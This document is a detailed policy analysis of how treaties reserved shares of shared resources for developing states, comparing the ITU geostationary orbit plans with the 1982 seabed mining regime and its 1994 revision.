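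The timing was much better by 1977, because many governments wanted satellites that could broadcast directly to homes but no such satellite was operating yet, so a plan took nothing away from anyone. The conference marked out 34 orbital positions, six degrees apart, between 37° West and 170° East. Several countries could share a position and even the same frequencies if their territories were far enough apart. Most countries received four or five television channels, while the Soviet Union got 65 and Australia 36.

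A government that wanted to depart from the plan needed the consent of every country that might be affected, and could not use different settings even if they caused no interference. Digital broadcasting then made the plan's technical assumptions obsolete, as the industrialised countries had predicted. *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting*, by Foggia and Mendas of the satellite operator Eutelsat, describes how a conference in 2000 rewrote the plan for digital signals and smaller dishes, which gave each country more capacity. A plan can keep up with technology if governments are willing to reopen it, though this one took 23 years.

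The 2000 conference also created a List of additional networks alongside the plan, and these networks later caused interference.

### The 1988 bargain

The second plan came out of the conference that the 1979 resolution had called for. The conference's task was to "guarantee in practice" equitable access for all countries. Its 1985 session settled the principles, and its 1988 session, with 120 countries taking part, turned them into a plan, according to ITU's *WARC ORB-88*.

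Each country received an allotment with three parts:

- one nominal orbital position;
- 800 MHz of spectrum in each direction, of which 300 MHz is in the C-band and 500 MHz in the higher Ku-band;
- a service area limited to its own territory.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. Group Allots Satellite Slots in Space* that the ITU had 165 members at the time. A few large countries have more than one orbital position, and Russia now has three.

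In return, the states with satellites kept many of their advantages. The bands that most operators already used remained first come, first served, with some procedural changes. Satellite systems already in the planned bands could stay for up to 20 years. Governments could also apply for networks in those bands beyond their allotments. Developing countries suspected that these extra networks would hinder them later, and accepted them only with significant restrictions.

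The technical work nearly failed. The planners wanted each country's signal to be at least 26 decibels (about 400 times) stronger than the combined interference, but the computer could not meet this target once it also had to fit in the existing systems. A group of experts then adjusted the plan by hand and got every country except Canada to at least 20 decibels (100 times). Canada accepted less because the interference came from its own satellites.

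Two days before the conference ended, many delegations complained about their allotments, including some that had met the target. The chairman, Ilija Stojanovic of Yugoslavia, kept the plan off the agenda and asked the dissatisfied governments to settle with the countries causing their interference. Time was short and most countries already had an acceptable allotment, so the rest came under pressure to give way. The conference adopted the plan on its last day.

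Some governments were meanwhile still claiming positions on a first-come, first-served basis. After failing to get the position it had asked for, Spain filed on 4 October for a new satellite system there. It then persuaded the conference to move the cut-off date for recognising such systems from 29 August to 5 October.

### From allotment to working network

A government has to convert its allotment before using it. Many delegations had expected to do this without anyone's permission. Late in the 1988 conference they learned that two networks could both comply with the plan and still interfere with each other, for example if one carried television and its neighbour carried weaker signals. The conference added a technical annex under which a government does not have to start negotiations if it arranges its signals within each band in a set way.

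ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B)* (2020) describes the steps:

1. The government sends the details of its network to the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, no more than eight years before it plans to start using it.
2. The Bureau calculates whether the network would disturb other countries' allotments, registered networks or earlier applications. It publishes the names of the governments affected, which have four months to comment.
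3. The applicant gets their agreement, or changes the network until it no longer affects them.
4. The applicant sends in the final details. The Bureau adds the network to a List attached to the plan and removes the converted allotment.
5. The government notifies the frequencies and brings them into use as for any other network, but it has eight years from the first step, or up to eleven if a launch fails.

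A government that misses the deadline loses its place on the List but gets its allotment back, whereas an ordinary filing lapses, as Nigeria's did at 9.5° West. This fallback is probably the plan's most valuable feature for a country whose first attempt at a satellite may well run out of money.

Additional networks go through the same steps, except that the government keeps its allotment. Their beams may cover other countries only with those countries' express consent.

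The allotments rest on dated technical assumptions. ITU (2023) told its governing Council that the plan assumes ground antennas 5.5 metres across in the C-band and 2.7 metres in the Ku-band, much larger than the dishes in wide use today. A country that wants a modern service may therefore have to ask for more than its allotment provides. In 2019 governments created an easier procedure for countries with no network on the List, but no country had used it by March 2025, according to ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025).

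### How many allotments are in use

Notes in ITU's tables suggest that by May 2023 ten governments had converted all or part of an allotment: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. None of the ten is African. About 180 countries had an allotment then. Fewer than ten may have had a satellite operating, because conversion comes years before launch.

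Far more networks came in as additional systems. In the Ku-band part of the plan, the List had 126 networks, including the converted allotments. France had 28, including those it filed for Eutelsat. Russia had 19, including those for the satellite organisation Intersputnik, and Luxembourg had 8. Africa had two, both filed by Côte d'Ivoire for RASCOM, a regional satellite organisation.

RASCOM at least suggests how small countries could use the planned bands, since a satellite that none of them could fill alone might pay for itself if they share it. Developing countries insisted on this option in 1988. That year's rules generally suspended members' own allotments while a shared system was running, so that members could return to their allotments afterwards.

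On the benefits test, this is a poor result after 35 years. It fits Dizard's estimate that no more than a tenth of ITU members needed direct access to the orbit. But it doesn't show that the plan was a mistake. Several developing countries have launched satellites in the unplanned bands, and a reservation can be worth having as insurance if it is still usable when the country needs it.

### What happened to the shares while they waited

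The broadcasting plan shows how a reserved share can lose its value. For each entry outside the Americas, the ITU gives a protection margin in decibels. A margin of zero means that interference is exactly at the permitted level, and a negative margin means that it is higher. The ITU calculates these margins from the networks in its records, not from measurements in orbit.

Uganda's lowest margin for its downlink, the signal from satellite to ground, was 3.6 decibels in 2000 and −22.26 in May 2023. The worsening as a multiple is:

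10^((3.6 + 22.26)/10) = 10^2.586 ≈ 385

In 2000, Uganda's channels could have tolerated a little over twice the interference they faced. By 2023, interference at the worst point was about 168 times the permitted level. The treaty still reserved Uganda's share, but a Ugandan broadcaster could hardly have used it.

| Country | Lowest margin, 2000 (dB) | Lowest margin, 2023 (dB) | Interference multiplied by | Highest margin, 2023 (dB) |
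|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 3.60 | −22.26 | 385 | −21.55 |
| Chad | 8.77 | −20.70 | 885 | −16.63 |
| Nigeria | 3.52 | 2.27 | 1.3 | 7.82 |
| Belgium | 1.73 | −19.40 | 130 | −16.75 |
| Greece | −0.43 | −23.12 | 186 | −0.69 |
| Germany | −0.18 | −0.64 | 1.1 | 2.75 |

Belgium and Greece lost heavily too, and Nigeria lost hardly anything, so Uganda's figures are weak evidence that rich countries crowded out a poor one. Greece's highest margin shows that part of its entry stayed in fair condition, while no part of Uganda's or Belgium's did.

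Orbital position explains more about the countries' margins than income does. Uganda, Chad and Saudi Arabia share a position at 17° East, between two of the busiest positions for European television satellites, and Saudi Arabia's margin fell to −21.38. Namibia and Equatorial Guinea, whose margins were still positive, share 18.8° West with Germany.

The gains were much less evenly spread than the losses. Of 115 additional networks on the broadcasting downlink List, Luxembourg had 14, Japan, the Netherlands and Papua New Guinea had 9 each, and Eutelsat had 8. No country in sub-Saharan Africa had any.

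### The rule about silence

These networks needed the agreement of the countries they affected, and many got it because those countries did not reply. ITU's *Appendix 30B (Rev.WRC-15) Provisions and associated Plan for the fixed-satellite service* shows how this "implicit agreement" worked in the 1988 plan. If an affected government did not answer within four months, the Bureau counted it as refusing. The applicant could then ask the Bureau to send a reminder, and if the government still had not decided 30 days later, the Bureau counted it as agreeing.

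According to ITU, increasing use of implicit agreement damaged the broadcasting plan. The losses also built up, because each time the Bureau accepts a network, it updates its calculations and judges the next applicant against the new, lower margin. A telecommunications ministry with no satellite has no operator complaining about interference, and may have nobody who can interpret the technical notice. Belgium's losses suggest that even a well-staffed government may pay little attention to a share it isn't using.

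The 1988 plan has held up better. Most of its allotments were close to or above the present standard of 21 decibels, at which the signal is 126 times as strong as the interference. But in the Ku-band, implicit agreement had worsened 23 allotments, 10 of them African. Malawi's had fallen to −9 decibels, so the interference would have been eight times as strong as the signal.

A negotiator who wants a reservation to last should make sure that silence always counts as refusal, and should ask for regularly published figures on the condition of each share. Without them, a government may only discover that its share has deteriorated when it tries to order a satellite.

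### The repair

In 2019 ITU members adopted Resolution 559, which let countries with badly damaged broadcasting entries apply for new ones, usually at another position. The Bureau found 55 governments eligible, of which 45 applied and 41 completed the process. The 2023 conference added their new entries to the plan. Forty replaced damaged entries, and one was South Sudan's first. Afghanistan, Equatorial Guinea, Malta and Seychelles did not finish in time but can try again at the 2027 conference.

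Uganda moved to 26.6° West, where its lowest downlink margin was −4.65 decibels when it applied. Interference at the worst point would still be about three times the permitted level, but far below 168 times. Belgium and Greece did not apply.

The 2023 conference also changed the rule under both plans so that anyone whose network would worsen a country's share beyond a set tolerance now needs that country's explicit agreement, as ITU's *Space Plans* explains. Countries can also apply to restore damaged allotments in the 1988 plan, and two had done so by March 2025.

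Non-leading states could get these repairs because the plans are part of a treaty that the ITU revises every few years, and each member has a vote. But the repairs came only after other countries had used the spectrum for two decades. In 2025, seven members still had no allotment in the 1988 plan, mostly because they joined the ITU after the plan was adopted. The ITU was contacting them to help find positions. It had warned in 2023 that each additional network makes a clean position harder to find.

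### Tonga and the paper satellites

Tonga benefited from the first-come, first-served system without having a satellite or relying on an orbit plan. Between 1988 and 1990 it filed for 16 geostationary positions over the Pacific, far more than a country of about 100,000 people could use. Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, objected that Tonga meant to trade the positions rather than use them. Tonga gave up most of its claims, kept about six, and leased positions to foreign operators. A private company, Tongasat, managed the business and kept a share of the income, so the benefit to the country is hard to judge.

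Tonga's success depended on filing early for positions that Asian operators were about to need. Other governments could easily copy the method, and many did. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) describes "paper satellites" as filings made with no real intention or ability to launch. A government can use them to keep competitors out, to sell or lease the rights, or to hold a place for a future national programme. Holding a place this way is much like having an allotment, except that a paper satellite delays everyone behind it in the queue.

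Oberst, a telecommunications lawyer, reported in *Equitable Access To Space* that by December 2001 the ITU had a backlog of 1,409 filings and a delay of almost three years. Colombia proposed giving priority to countries with no registered networks, and barring a country from refiling for a position after its first filing was cancelled. Other governments objected that operators could not finance a satellite if a newcomer might be given priority over them. Oberst thought most of the proposals had no chance. Colombia also had little leverage to support them. In the early 1980s it had refused to coordinate a satellite because of its Bogotá claim, and the United States launched it anyway in 1983.

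Governments chose to make filing more demanding for everyone. Applicants now have to pay fees, submit evidence of a real satellite project, and meet a deadline or lose the filing. Rich countries can be refused extensions too. In July 2026 Space Intel Report wrote that the ITU had refused Australia more time for its Optus 11 satellite because buying an untested design was a known risk. These rules reduced speculation, but they also make it harder for a poor country to hold a position while it raises money, whereas an allotment does not expire in this way.

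### Low orbits, where no plan exists

Neither plan covers satellites in low orbits, which are up to about 2,000 km high. In early July 2026, SpaceX's Starlink had more than 10,700 of the roughly 16,200 active satellites there, according to Phenomenal World.

In most of the bands these satellites use, an operator must coordinate with those that filed before it. To discourage filings for constellations that are never built, governments agreed in 2019 that an operator must have a tenth of its satellites in orbit within two years of the usual seven-year deadline, half within five years of it and all within seven. A company that can launch quickly will find these targets easier to meet than a government building its first constellation.

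The 1988 method would not work in low orbit, because a low satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so there is no fixed position above a country to reserve. A plan would have to divide something else, such as frequencies, numbers of satellites or a share of each constellation's capacity. Dividing frequencies or satellite numbers could leave most countries with too little to run a useful network, since continuous coverage takes many satellites. Reserving capacity would be more practical, but an operator would have to provide it.

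The next opportunity to raise the subject is the 2027 radio conference. About 80 per cent of its agenda concerns satellites and other systems above the ground, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ITU Secretary-General* (2026). But governments would be asking a company with thousands of working satellites in low orbit to make room, whereas the broadcasting positions they divided up in 1977 were unoccupied.

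## Reserving a share with a joint operator: the 1982 seabed terms

A country with a reserved orbital position still has to find its own satellite. Developing countries sought to avoid this problem on the seabed by having both mine sites set aside for them and an international company to do the mining.

Industrialised states wanted an authority that would license companies and have little discretion. The G77 wanted the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to do all the mining through its own company, the Enterprise, perhaps with partners. According to Nandan and colleagues, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger supplied much of the compromise. In April 1976 he offered a system in which each company would propose two sites and the ISA would take one. G77 members objected that the Enterprise could not use a site without money or equipment. In September Kissinger offered provisions for sharing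 technology and a way to finance the Enterprise so that it could start at about the same time as private miners.

The leading state had therefore proposed the outline of the system it later voted against. By 1981 a new administration was objecting to the Enterprise's funding and the compulsory technology transfer.

### The parallel system

Companies and the Enterprise were to mine side by side, so negotiators called this the parallel system. The treaty text, in the version that the United Nations (1982) adopted, sets out these steps:

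1. A company finds a member state to sponsor it, and surveys an area large and rich enough for two mines. The area does not have to be in one piece.
2. The company divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. It gives the ISA all its data on both parts, including maps, samples, the abundance of nodules and their metal content.
3. The ISA has 45 days to choose which part to reserve. It can take another 45 days if it asks an independent expert to check that the data are complete.
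4. The ISA must approve the company's plan for the other part if it meets the rules, unless someone else applied first, the ISA has closed the area to mining, or the sponsoring state already holds too many sites. The company gets exclusive rights under a contract that the ISA cannot revise without its consent.
5. When the company signs, the part that the ISA chose becomes a reserved area. The Enterprise can mine it alone or with partners. If the Enterprise decides not to, a developing state or a company it sponsors can apply.

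Mining companies got nearly automatic access, and in return developing states got one surveyed site for every site a company received, without paying for the survey.

### Why the applicant has reason to divide fairly

An article hosted by UC Davis compares the rule to sharing a cake by "I cut, you choose." The company does best by dividing the area it has surveyed into two parts of equal value. Suppose the area is worth 200. If the company divides it into parts worth 100 each, it keeps 100 whichever part the ISA takes. If the parts are worth 130 and 70, the ISA can see this from the data and take the more valuable one, leaving the company with 70.

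This only works if both sides can see the same values. Suppose the two parts each look worth 100 in the data the ISA sees, but the company knows from its own tests that its collecting machine works badly in the sediment of one of them. That part is really worth 60, and the other 140. If the ISA picks at random, the company gets 100 on average and gains nothing from its secret. To profit, it has to influence the choice, which it could do by moving the boundary slightly so that the poor part looks worth 105 and the good part 95. An ISA that relies on the data will then reserve the poor part, and the company will keep a site worth nearly 140.

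The requirement to hand over all data makes this harder but does not rule it out. The independent expert checks only whether the required data are there, and those data describe the seabed and the nodules, not how well a particular machine performs. The ISA could prevent the trick by drawing lots, but it could then no longer punish an obviously unequal division.

A later applicant may also depend on the first company's survey. Greenpeace (2020), a campaign group, notes that a Cook Islands company used information from the contractor GSR when it applied for the area reserved from GSR's application.

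### What the other terms were for

The remaining terms dealt with problems that reserved areas alone could not solve. Most of the objections in the table came from the governments of countries that had mining firms.

| Term | Problem | Who wanted it | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for the Enterprise | A new company with no assets could not borrow enough for a mine | The G77, with an American offer in 1976 | Governments would be paying for a competitor to their own firms |
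| Technology transfer | The Enterprise would have a site but no means of mining it | The G77, especially newly industrialised countries | Firms could lose control of technology they had paid to develop |
| Production ceiling | Seabed metal could reduce exporters' earnings | Countries with mines on land | Profitable mines might not get permission to produce |
| Fees and profit shares | Humanity was supposed to benefit from its common heritage | The G77 | Payments would make a risky investment less attractive |
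| Review conference | Many G77 members accepted private mining only as a temporary arrangement | The G77, although the idea first came up alongside Kissinger's offers | Changes could bind a state that had rejected them |

### The Enterprise and its money

The Enterprise was to mine, transport, process and sell the metals. A board of 15 people, elected by all ISA members, would run it on commercial principles. The Enterprise could not give customers non-commercial discounts.

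The treaty's members were to provide enough money for the Enterprise to carry out one complete mining project. They would lend half of it long-term and interest-free, and guarantee the Enterprise's borrowing for the other half. Each would contribute in proportion to its share of the UN budget. This duty fell on every member, rich or poor, although Macmillan's mathematics textbook chapter *Divide-and-Choose* describes the Enterprise as funded by developed countries.

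The expected cost rose during the negotiations. According to the International Seabed Authority's history of the Enterprise, a 1969 study by the UN Secretary-General suggested that developing seabed minerals might cost about $100 million. By 1982 an estimate for a pioneer mine was almost $1.5 billion. At that price, members would have had to lend $750 million and guarantee another $750 million. The United States, which then paid a quarter of the UN budget, would have lent about $188 million.

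Private miners had reason to see the Enterprise as a favoured competitor. An interest-free loan of $750 million would save it $75 million a year at an interest rate of 10 per cent. It would also receive surveyed sites, a guaranteed part of the production ceiling, and up to ten years of commercial production without payments to the ISA. Supporters could answer that a newcomer needed this help to compete with established companies. But the treaty did not require the Enterprise to show, before it received the loans, that it could manage without them.

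### The duty to transfer technology

The Enterprise would have had to pay for the technology, although critics often described this duty as if firms had to give their inventions away. The United Nations text requires a contractor to offer its mining technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions", and only if the Enterprise cannot buy something equally good on the open market. An arbitrator could decide whether the price was fair. "Technology" includes designs, manuals and training as well as equipment.

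The duty was more demanding when a contractor used equipment that belonged to another firm and was not generally on sale. The contractor had to obtain that firm's written promise to supply the Enterprise too, and could not use the equipment without it. A supplier with no interest in seabed mining could therefore force a contractor to use worse equipment by refusing. A contractor that broke its undertakings risked a fine or the loss of its contract.

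A developing state that applied for the reserved half of a contractor's area could ask for the same help, unless the Enterprise had already asked for it. The state could not pass the technology to a third country.

The duty was to end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. If the Enterprise never produced anything, the ten years would never start, so a company signing a contract could not know how long the duty would last.

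The duty also covered only technology for activities on the international seabed, although most of a mine's capital cost was for processing the ore on land. If the Enterprise could not obtain processing technology, the ISA could only call together the member states that had access to it, and those states had to take "all feasible measures" under their own laws to make it available.

### The production ceiling

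The ceiling limited seabed nickel to part of the growth in world demand, so that existing mines could keep their sales. It was to apply for up to 25 years, starting five years before the first commercial production. In simplified form, the limit for year *t* was:

(N₁ − N₀) + 0.6 × (Nₜ − N₁)

N₀ is world nickel consumption in the year before the period starts, N₁ is consumption in the year before the first mine opens, and Nₜ is consumption in year *t*. All three come from a trend line fitted to the previous 15 years. Seabed miners could therefore supply all the growth in consumption over the first five years and 60 per cent of the growth after that.

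Suppose N₀ is 700,000 tonnes and consumption grows by 3 per cent a year. N₁ is then about 811,500 tonnes, and the limit in the first year of mining is about 126,000 tonnes. The treaty set aside 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise. The remaining 88,000 would be enough for two private mines, each producing a representative 39,000 tonnes a year. By the tenth year of mining the limit would be about 279,000 tonnes, enough for the Enterprise's share and six private mines.

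Slower growth would have left much less room for private mines. The formula assumed growth of at least 3 per cent, but the limit could never exceed the actual growth in the trend. If consumption had grown by only 1 per cent a year, the first-year limit would have been about 43,000 tonnes. After the Enterprise's share, about 5,000 tonnes would have remained, too little for any private mine. A company could have spent years on surveys and then been refused permission to produce because demand for steel had slowed.

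The ceiling also protected some of the exporters who wanted it better than others. Output of other metals was tied to nickel, and the representative mine produced a tonne of cobalt for every ten of nickel. Mines that filled a 126,000-tonne nickel limit would therefore produce about 12,600 tonnes of cobalt, when the world used only a few tens of thousands. Nickel exporters would have kept most of their market, but Zaire could have lost a large part of its cobalt market. The treaty provided for compensation or other help to developing countries in this position, but left the details for later.

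Kissinger had accepted temporary limits on seabed production in 1976, provided that the market would determine output afterwards. The Reagan administration objected to limits that protected producers on land.

### Fees and profit shares

An applicant would pay $500,000 for the ISA to process its application, and then $1 million a year until production began. After that it could choose between two ways of paying:

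- a charge of 5 per cent of the value of its metals for ten years, and 12 per cent afterwards;
- a charge of 2 per cent, later 4 per cent, plus a share of its profits.

The profit share rose with the company's return on investment. It ranged from 35 to 50 per cent until the company had recovered its development costs with interest, and from 40 to 70 per cent afterwards. These rates were less severe than they look because they applied only to profits attributed to mining, not to transport or processing. For a company producing nickel, copper and cobalt, at least a quarter of the total profit counted as mining profit.

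The table applies both methods to the standard case in the MIT model, a mine that costs $560 million to develop and $100 million a year to run. It assumes that a quarter of the profit comes from mining. Amounts are in millions of dollars for an early year of production.

| Revenue | Charge only | Charge plus profit share |
|---|---|---|
| 193.5 (a quarter below the standard case) | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| 258 (standard case) | 12.9 | 14.4 |
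| 322.5 (a quarter above) | 16.1 | 23.3 |

The second method moves some of the risk from the company to the ISA, so a cautious company might prefer it even though it costs slightly more in the standard case.

Mining states seem to have disliked payments less than the other terms, although the United States listed revenue-sharing among its concerns in 1981. Nandan and colleagues record that six of these states passed their own seabed mining laws between 1980 and 1985. Those laws had no reserved sites, production limits or compulsory transfer of technology, but they included a levy, at a much lower rate, to share some of the profits internationally.

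### The review conference and the council

Fifteen years after commercial mining began, members were to hold a conference on whether the system had worked. Members would consider, among other things, whether anyone had mined the reserved areas effectively and whether developing states had received a fair share of the benefits. They would try to reach consensus for five years. If they failed, three-quarters of the member states could adopt changes during the following year. The changes would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them, but would not affect existing contracts.

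If all of the roughly 150 states at the law of the sea conference had joined the treaty, a three-quarters majority would have been 113 states. The G77 had more members than that, so it could in principle have ended private mining for new applicants without the consent of any industrialised state. This made the parallel system acceptable to the G77 as a trial, but it meant the United States would be joining a treaty whose most important terms others could rewrite.

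Control of the ISA's 36-member council raised a similar worry. Four seats were for the largest investors in seabed mining and four for large consumers or importers of the metals, with at least one seat in each group reserved for Eastern Europe. Many decisions needed three-quarters of the votes, so ten members could block them if everyone voted. Western mining states would have needed allies, or some of the 18 regional seats, to reach ten. The mining rules required consensus, which protected these states better but also let any other council member hold them up.

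### An operator compared with a reserved share alone

A reserved mine site keeps its value better than a reserved orbital position. Uganda's broadcasting share deteriorated because other countries' satellites interfered with it, whereas seabed nodules stay in place until someone collects them. But a site earns nothing until someone mines it, so a state that cannot mine may wait indefinitely for income.

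The Enterprise was meant to end the wait, and the possible gain was large. In the MIT standard case, a mine's revenue exceeds its running costs by $158 million a year, or by $102 million after deducting $56 million a year to spread the development cost over ten years. The ISA would receive only about $13 million a year from a private mine paying the simple charge. But an owner takes much more of the risk. If revenue fell by a quarter, the owner's surplus would drop to about $38 million, while the charge would fall only to about $10 million. Developing countries would also have guaranteed part of the Enterprise's debts.

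The operator's main weakness was that it depended on states that opposed it for nearly everything it needed. In 1989 the Convention had 42 ratifications, all from developing countries except Iceland's. Those states paid 4 per cent of the UN budget. On that scale they would have owed about $30 million of the $750 million in loans, and few banks would have lent the other half of the money on their guarantees. The treaty required members to agree on measures to cover a shortfall, but it could not oblige non-members to pay.

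The technology, fees and reserved areas also depended on companies applying to the ISA, because each began with a contract. If no companies applied, the Enterprise could still apply for a site anywhere in the Area, but it would have to pay for the survey itself, and no contractor would have a duty to sell it equipment. The orbit plans did not have this problem, since a country received its allotment whether or not anyone else launched a satellite.

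Weak markets would have hurt the Enterprise even if every government had supported it. *A Global Politics Perspective on Deep-Sea Mining* describes how the industry stalled in the 1980s and did not revive until the early twenty-first century. If the Enterprise had borrowed for a mine in 1985, it might have had large debts and no income.

A negotiator who wants a joint operator should therefore work out what that operator could do if the leading states stayed out. If it could do nothing, a right to buy into other companies' projects later may be safer than a company that needs its full capital at the start. The 1982 terms already allowed the Enterprise to form joint ventures with partners who could bring money and equipment. The 1994 Agreement required it to begin that way, as part of changes that Pecoraro and Shah (2026) consider a significant weakening of developing states' guarantees. The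 weaker partner in a joint venture gives up some control, and the venture still needs a company that wants to mine.

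## Responding when leading states refuse to join

Congress wrote the American seabed mining law of 1980 as a stopgap. It let companies explore under a national licence until a treaty took effect, and barred commercial mining before 1988. West Germany passed a similar law the same year, and Britain and France followed in 1981. These laws reassured investors but also made the four governments harder to bargain with, because they gave those governments a better fallback if the treaty talks failed.

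In March 1981 the new Reagan administration stopped negotiating and began reviewing the whole draft treaty. It returned in January 1982 with six objectives, which *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) sets out. Among other things, it wanted assured access for American companies, more say in decisions, no amendments without American consent and no compulsory transfer of private technology. It promised to support ratification if the talks met these objectives. Malone (1982), the head of the US delegation, told Congress in February that it was important to fashion a treaty the United States could join.

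### The last weeks of the conference

The American delegation arrived in March with 68 pages of amendments, known as the Green Book after the color of their cover. Nandan and colleagues record that the G77 considered them for two days and refused to negotiate on them. Canada, Australia, the Nordic countries and a few other Western states then drafted a compromise. It would have met most of Reagan's criteria and required the G77 to make large concessions on technology transfer, the review conference and a guaranteed American seat on the council. Malone refused to consider it, and the United States asked for a vote, which it lost by 130 to 4.

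The United States might therefore have had much of the 1994 deal twelve years earlier, although nobody can be sure that the G77 would have accepted the compromise. Leigh Ratiner, the delegation's deputy chairman, argued at the time that the United States could have won major changes on technology transfer and amendments if it had dropped its demands for near-total control of the ISA and complete removal of the production ceiling. His article is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Law of the Sea* (1982), a folder of White House papers from June of that year.

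Ratiner blamed the delegation's instructions, which were stricter than the President's public objectives, and officials' underlying belief that the United States could make a separate mining treaty with its allies if the talks failed. Ratiner was not neutral, having argued for continuing the talks, but wrote too early to benefit from hindsight.

### The concession to early investors

Companies that had already invested in seabed mining wanted to keep their sites whatever happened to the treaty. According to Ratiner, developing countries insisted on settling this issue first. They hoped a generous offer would attract America's allies and calm its mining industry.

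The conference adopted the offer as a resolution alongside the treaty. A state or company that had spent at least $30 million on seabed mining, including at least a tenth of that sum on a particular area, could register as a "pioneer investor". Registration gave it the exclusive right to explore that area before the treaty took effect, and priority over later applicants when mining began. Like any other applicant, it also had to offer a second site for the future ISA to reserve.

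France and Japan voted for the treaty despite American pleas for solidarity. The pioneer terms may have helped persuade them, though other parts of the treaty also appealed to them. India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union registered as pioneer investors in 1987, and China, South Korea and a mostly East European group followed later. The four consortia that included American companies never registered.

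In return, developing states also got surveyed sites and training places several years before the treaty was in force. The Preparatory Commission, which was setting up the ISA, agreed to waive the pioneers' annual fee of $1 million if they explored part of the reserved areas for the Enterprise at no charge and trained staff for it.

Companies did not have to choose between the treaty and national laws. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) expected companies that qualified as pioneers under the treaty, or as early explorers under national laws, to gain tangible advantages whichever system eventually governed mining.

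### The attempt at a separate treaty

American officials met their British, French and West German counterparts in London in June 1982 to discuss an agreement among mining states. According to the State Department's report, held at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, France and West Germany would not agree to recognise each other's mine sites or America's, because doing so would have broken the new treaty if they later joined it. They might accept a weaker agreement on consultation and overlapping claims. Britain saw no problem with full recognition but wanted another European country to take part.

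The report correctly predicted that France would sign the treaty, but West Germany, which it said would probably sign, did not. The four governments concluded a limited agreement that September. In 1984 they promised, along with Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, not to license mining where another member had already licensed it.

Canada warned Washington in 1982 that a treaty among a few states could not give companies secure title to seabed mining sites, because other countries would not have to respect it. The United States licensed four consortia to explore in 1984, and none went on to mine. Doubtful title may have deterred lenders, but low metal prices would have been enough to stop the projects.

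### What brought both sides back

The prospect of revenue from seabed mining had faded for developing states. The International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues Relating to the Deep Seabed Mining* (2002) collects documents in which the UN secretariat describes a recession in metal markets lasting a decade or more. Private investment in seabed mining had almost stopped by 1990, and a Russian delegate later said that commercial mining was at least 15 years away. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $13 million from a mine in 15 years is worth about $3 million today, so the G77 would be giving up less than it had thought in 1982.

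The production ceiling had also become harder to defend. Nickel consumption grew more slowly in the 1980s than the drafters had expected, so the formula would have allowed very little seabed mining. Even a government that still wanted to protect mines on land could see that the formula was no longer workable.

The end of the Cold War made compromise easier, because a developing state could more easily accept new terms without appearing to give in to one of two rival blocs. Governments in many regions were also turning towards private enterprise, which weakened the case for an international mining company with special privileges.

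As the sixtieth ratification approached, both sides came under pressure, because it would bring the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea into force with almost no industrialised members. Anderson (1995), in *Resolution and Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, notes that the first 60 members paid only a small part of the UN budget, so they would have struggled to finance the International Seabed Authority (ISA). Industrialised states would have had no say while the ISA's first members wrote its rules. They also wanted a stable treaty on navigation and coastal waters, and many of them already followed the Convention's rules on these as customary law.

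In 1989 the G77 offered to talk without preconditions. Anderson, a British Foreign Office lawyer who defended the eventual deal, calls the offer significant. The United States was sceptical at first but joined about 30 other governments when the UN Secretary-General opened informal talks in July 1990.

The secretariat kept no official record, and its notes did not commit anyone to a position. It first asked governments what they objected to and only later discussed solutions. From 1992 any government could attend, and 75 to 90 delegations did. In August 1993 negotiators from eleven countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Germany and the United States, circulated an anonymous draft, known as the Boat Paper, which soon became the basis for the final text.

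### How the Agreement changed a treaty without amending it

Developing states, especially those that had already ratified, opposed anything that looked like reopening the Convention. The negotiators therefore called the new text an agreement on "implementation", although it overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict. Anderson says they liked the word because it sounded constructive and did not suggest renegotiation.

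They also had to avoid ending up with two sets of rules, one for states that had ratified the old terms and another for newcomers. The solution had three parts:

- Any state that joined the Convention after July 1994 automatically accepted the Agreement too.
- A state that had already joined could sign under a simplified procedure. It was then bound after a year unless it objected.
- States could apply the Agreement provisionally from November 1994, before they had ratified it.

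An official's failure to answer a technical notice could damage a country's satellite allotment. Here, silence counted as consent only after a government had chosen to sign, which is much safer.

The table compares the old and new terms, as they appear in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994).

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
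|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors had to sell it to the Enterprise on fair terms if it could not buy an equivalent | The Enterprise and developing states use the open market or joint ventures, and governments must help if that fails |
| Production | A ceiling based on nickel consumption | No ceiling, but international trade rules limit subsidies |
| Enterprise | Members had to finance its first mine | Members owe it no money, and it must start with joint ventures and meet the same obligations as other contractors |
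| Fees | $500,000 to apply, $1 million a year, then set charges or profit shares | $250,000 to apply for each phase, an annual fee only once production starts, and rates in line with mining on land |
| Review | A conference whose changes could bind members that rejected them | No such conference, and amendments need consensus in the council |
| Council votes | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Two-thirds if consensus fails, unless a majority in one chamber objects, with some subjects still needing consensus |
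| Exporters on land | Compensation or other help, with details to follow | A fund for developing exporters, paid for by miners and voluntary gifts |

The Agreement left royalty rates to be set later. Any change to the payment system applies to an existing contract only if the contractor agrees, so early miners may be able to keep their original terms.

### How three states can block a decision

The council still has 36 members, but most of them now also belong to a voting chamber. There are four:

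- four large consumers or importers of the metals;
- four of the eight largest investors in seabed mining;
- four large exporters of the same metals from mines on land, including at least two developing states;
- all the developing states that hold the council's other 24 seats.

Developed states among those 24 belong to no chamber.

If the council fails to reach consensus on letting the Enterprise operate independently and all 36 members vote, approval needs 24 votes, and a majority in any chamber can block it.

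| For | Against | Where the opponents sit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 3 | All three in the investors' chamber | Fails |
| 33 | 3 | One in each of the three small chambers | Passes |
| 24 | 12 | Two in each small chamber, six among the other 24 seats | Passes |
| 23 | 13 | Anywhere | Fails |

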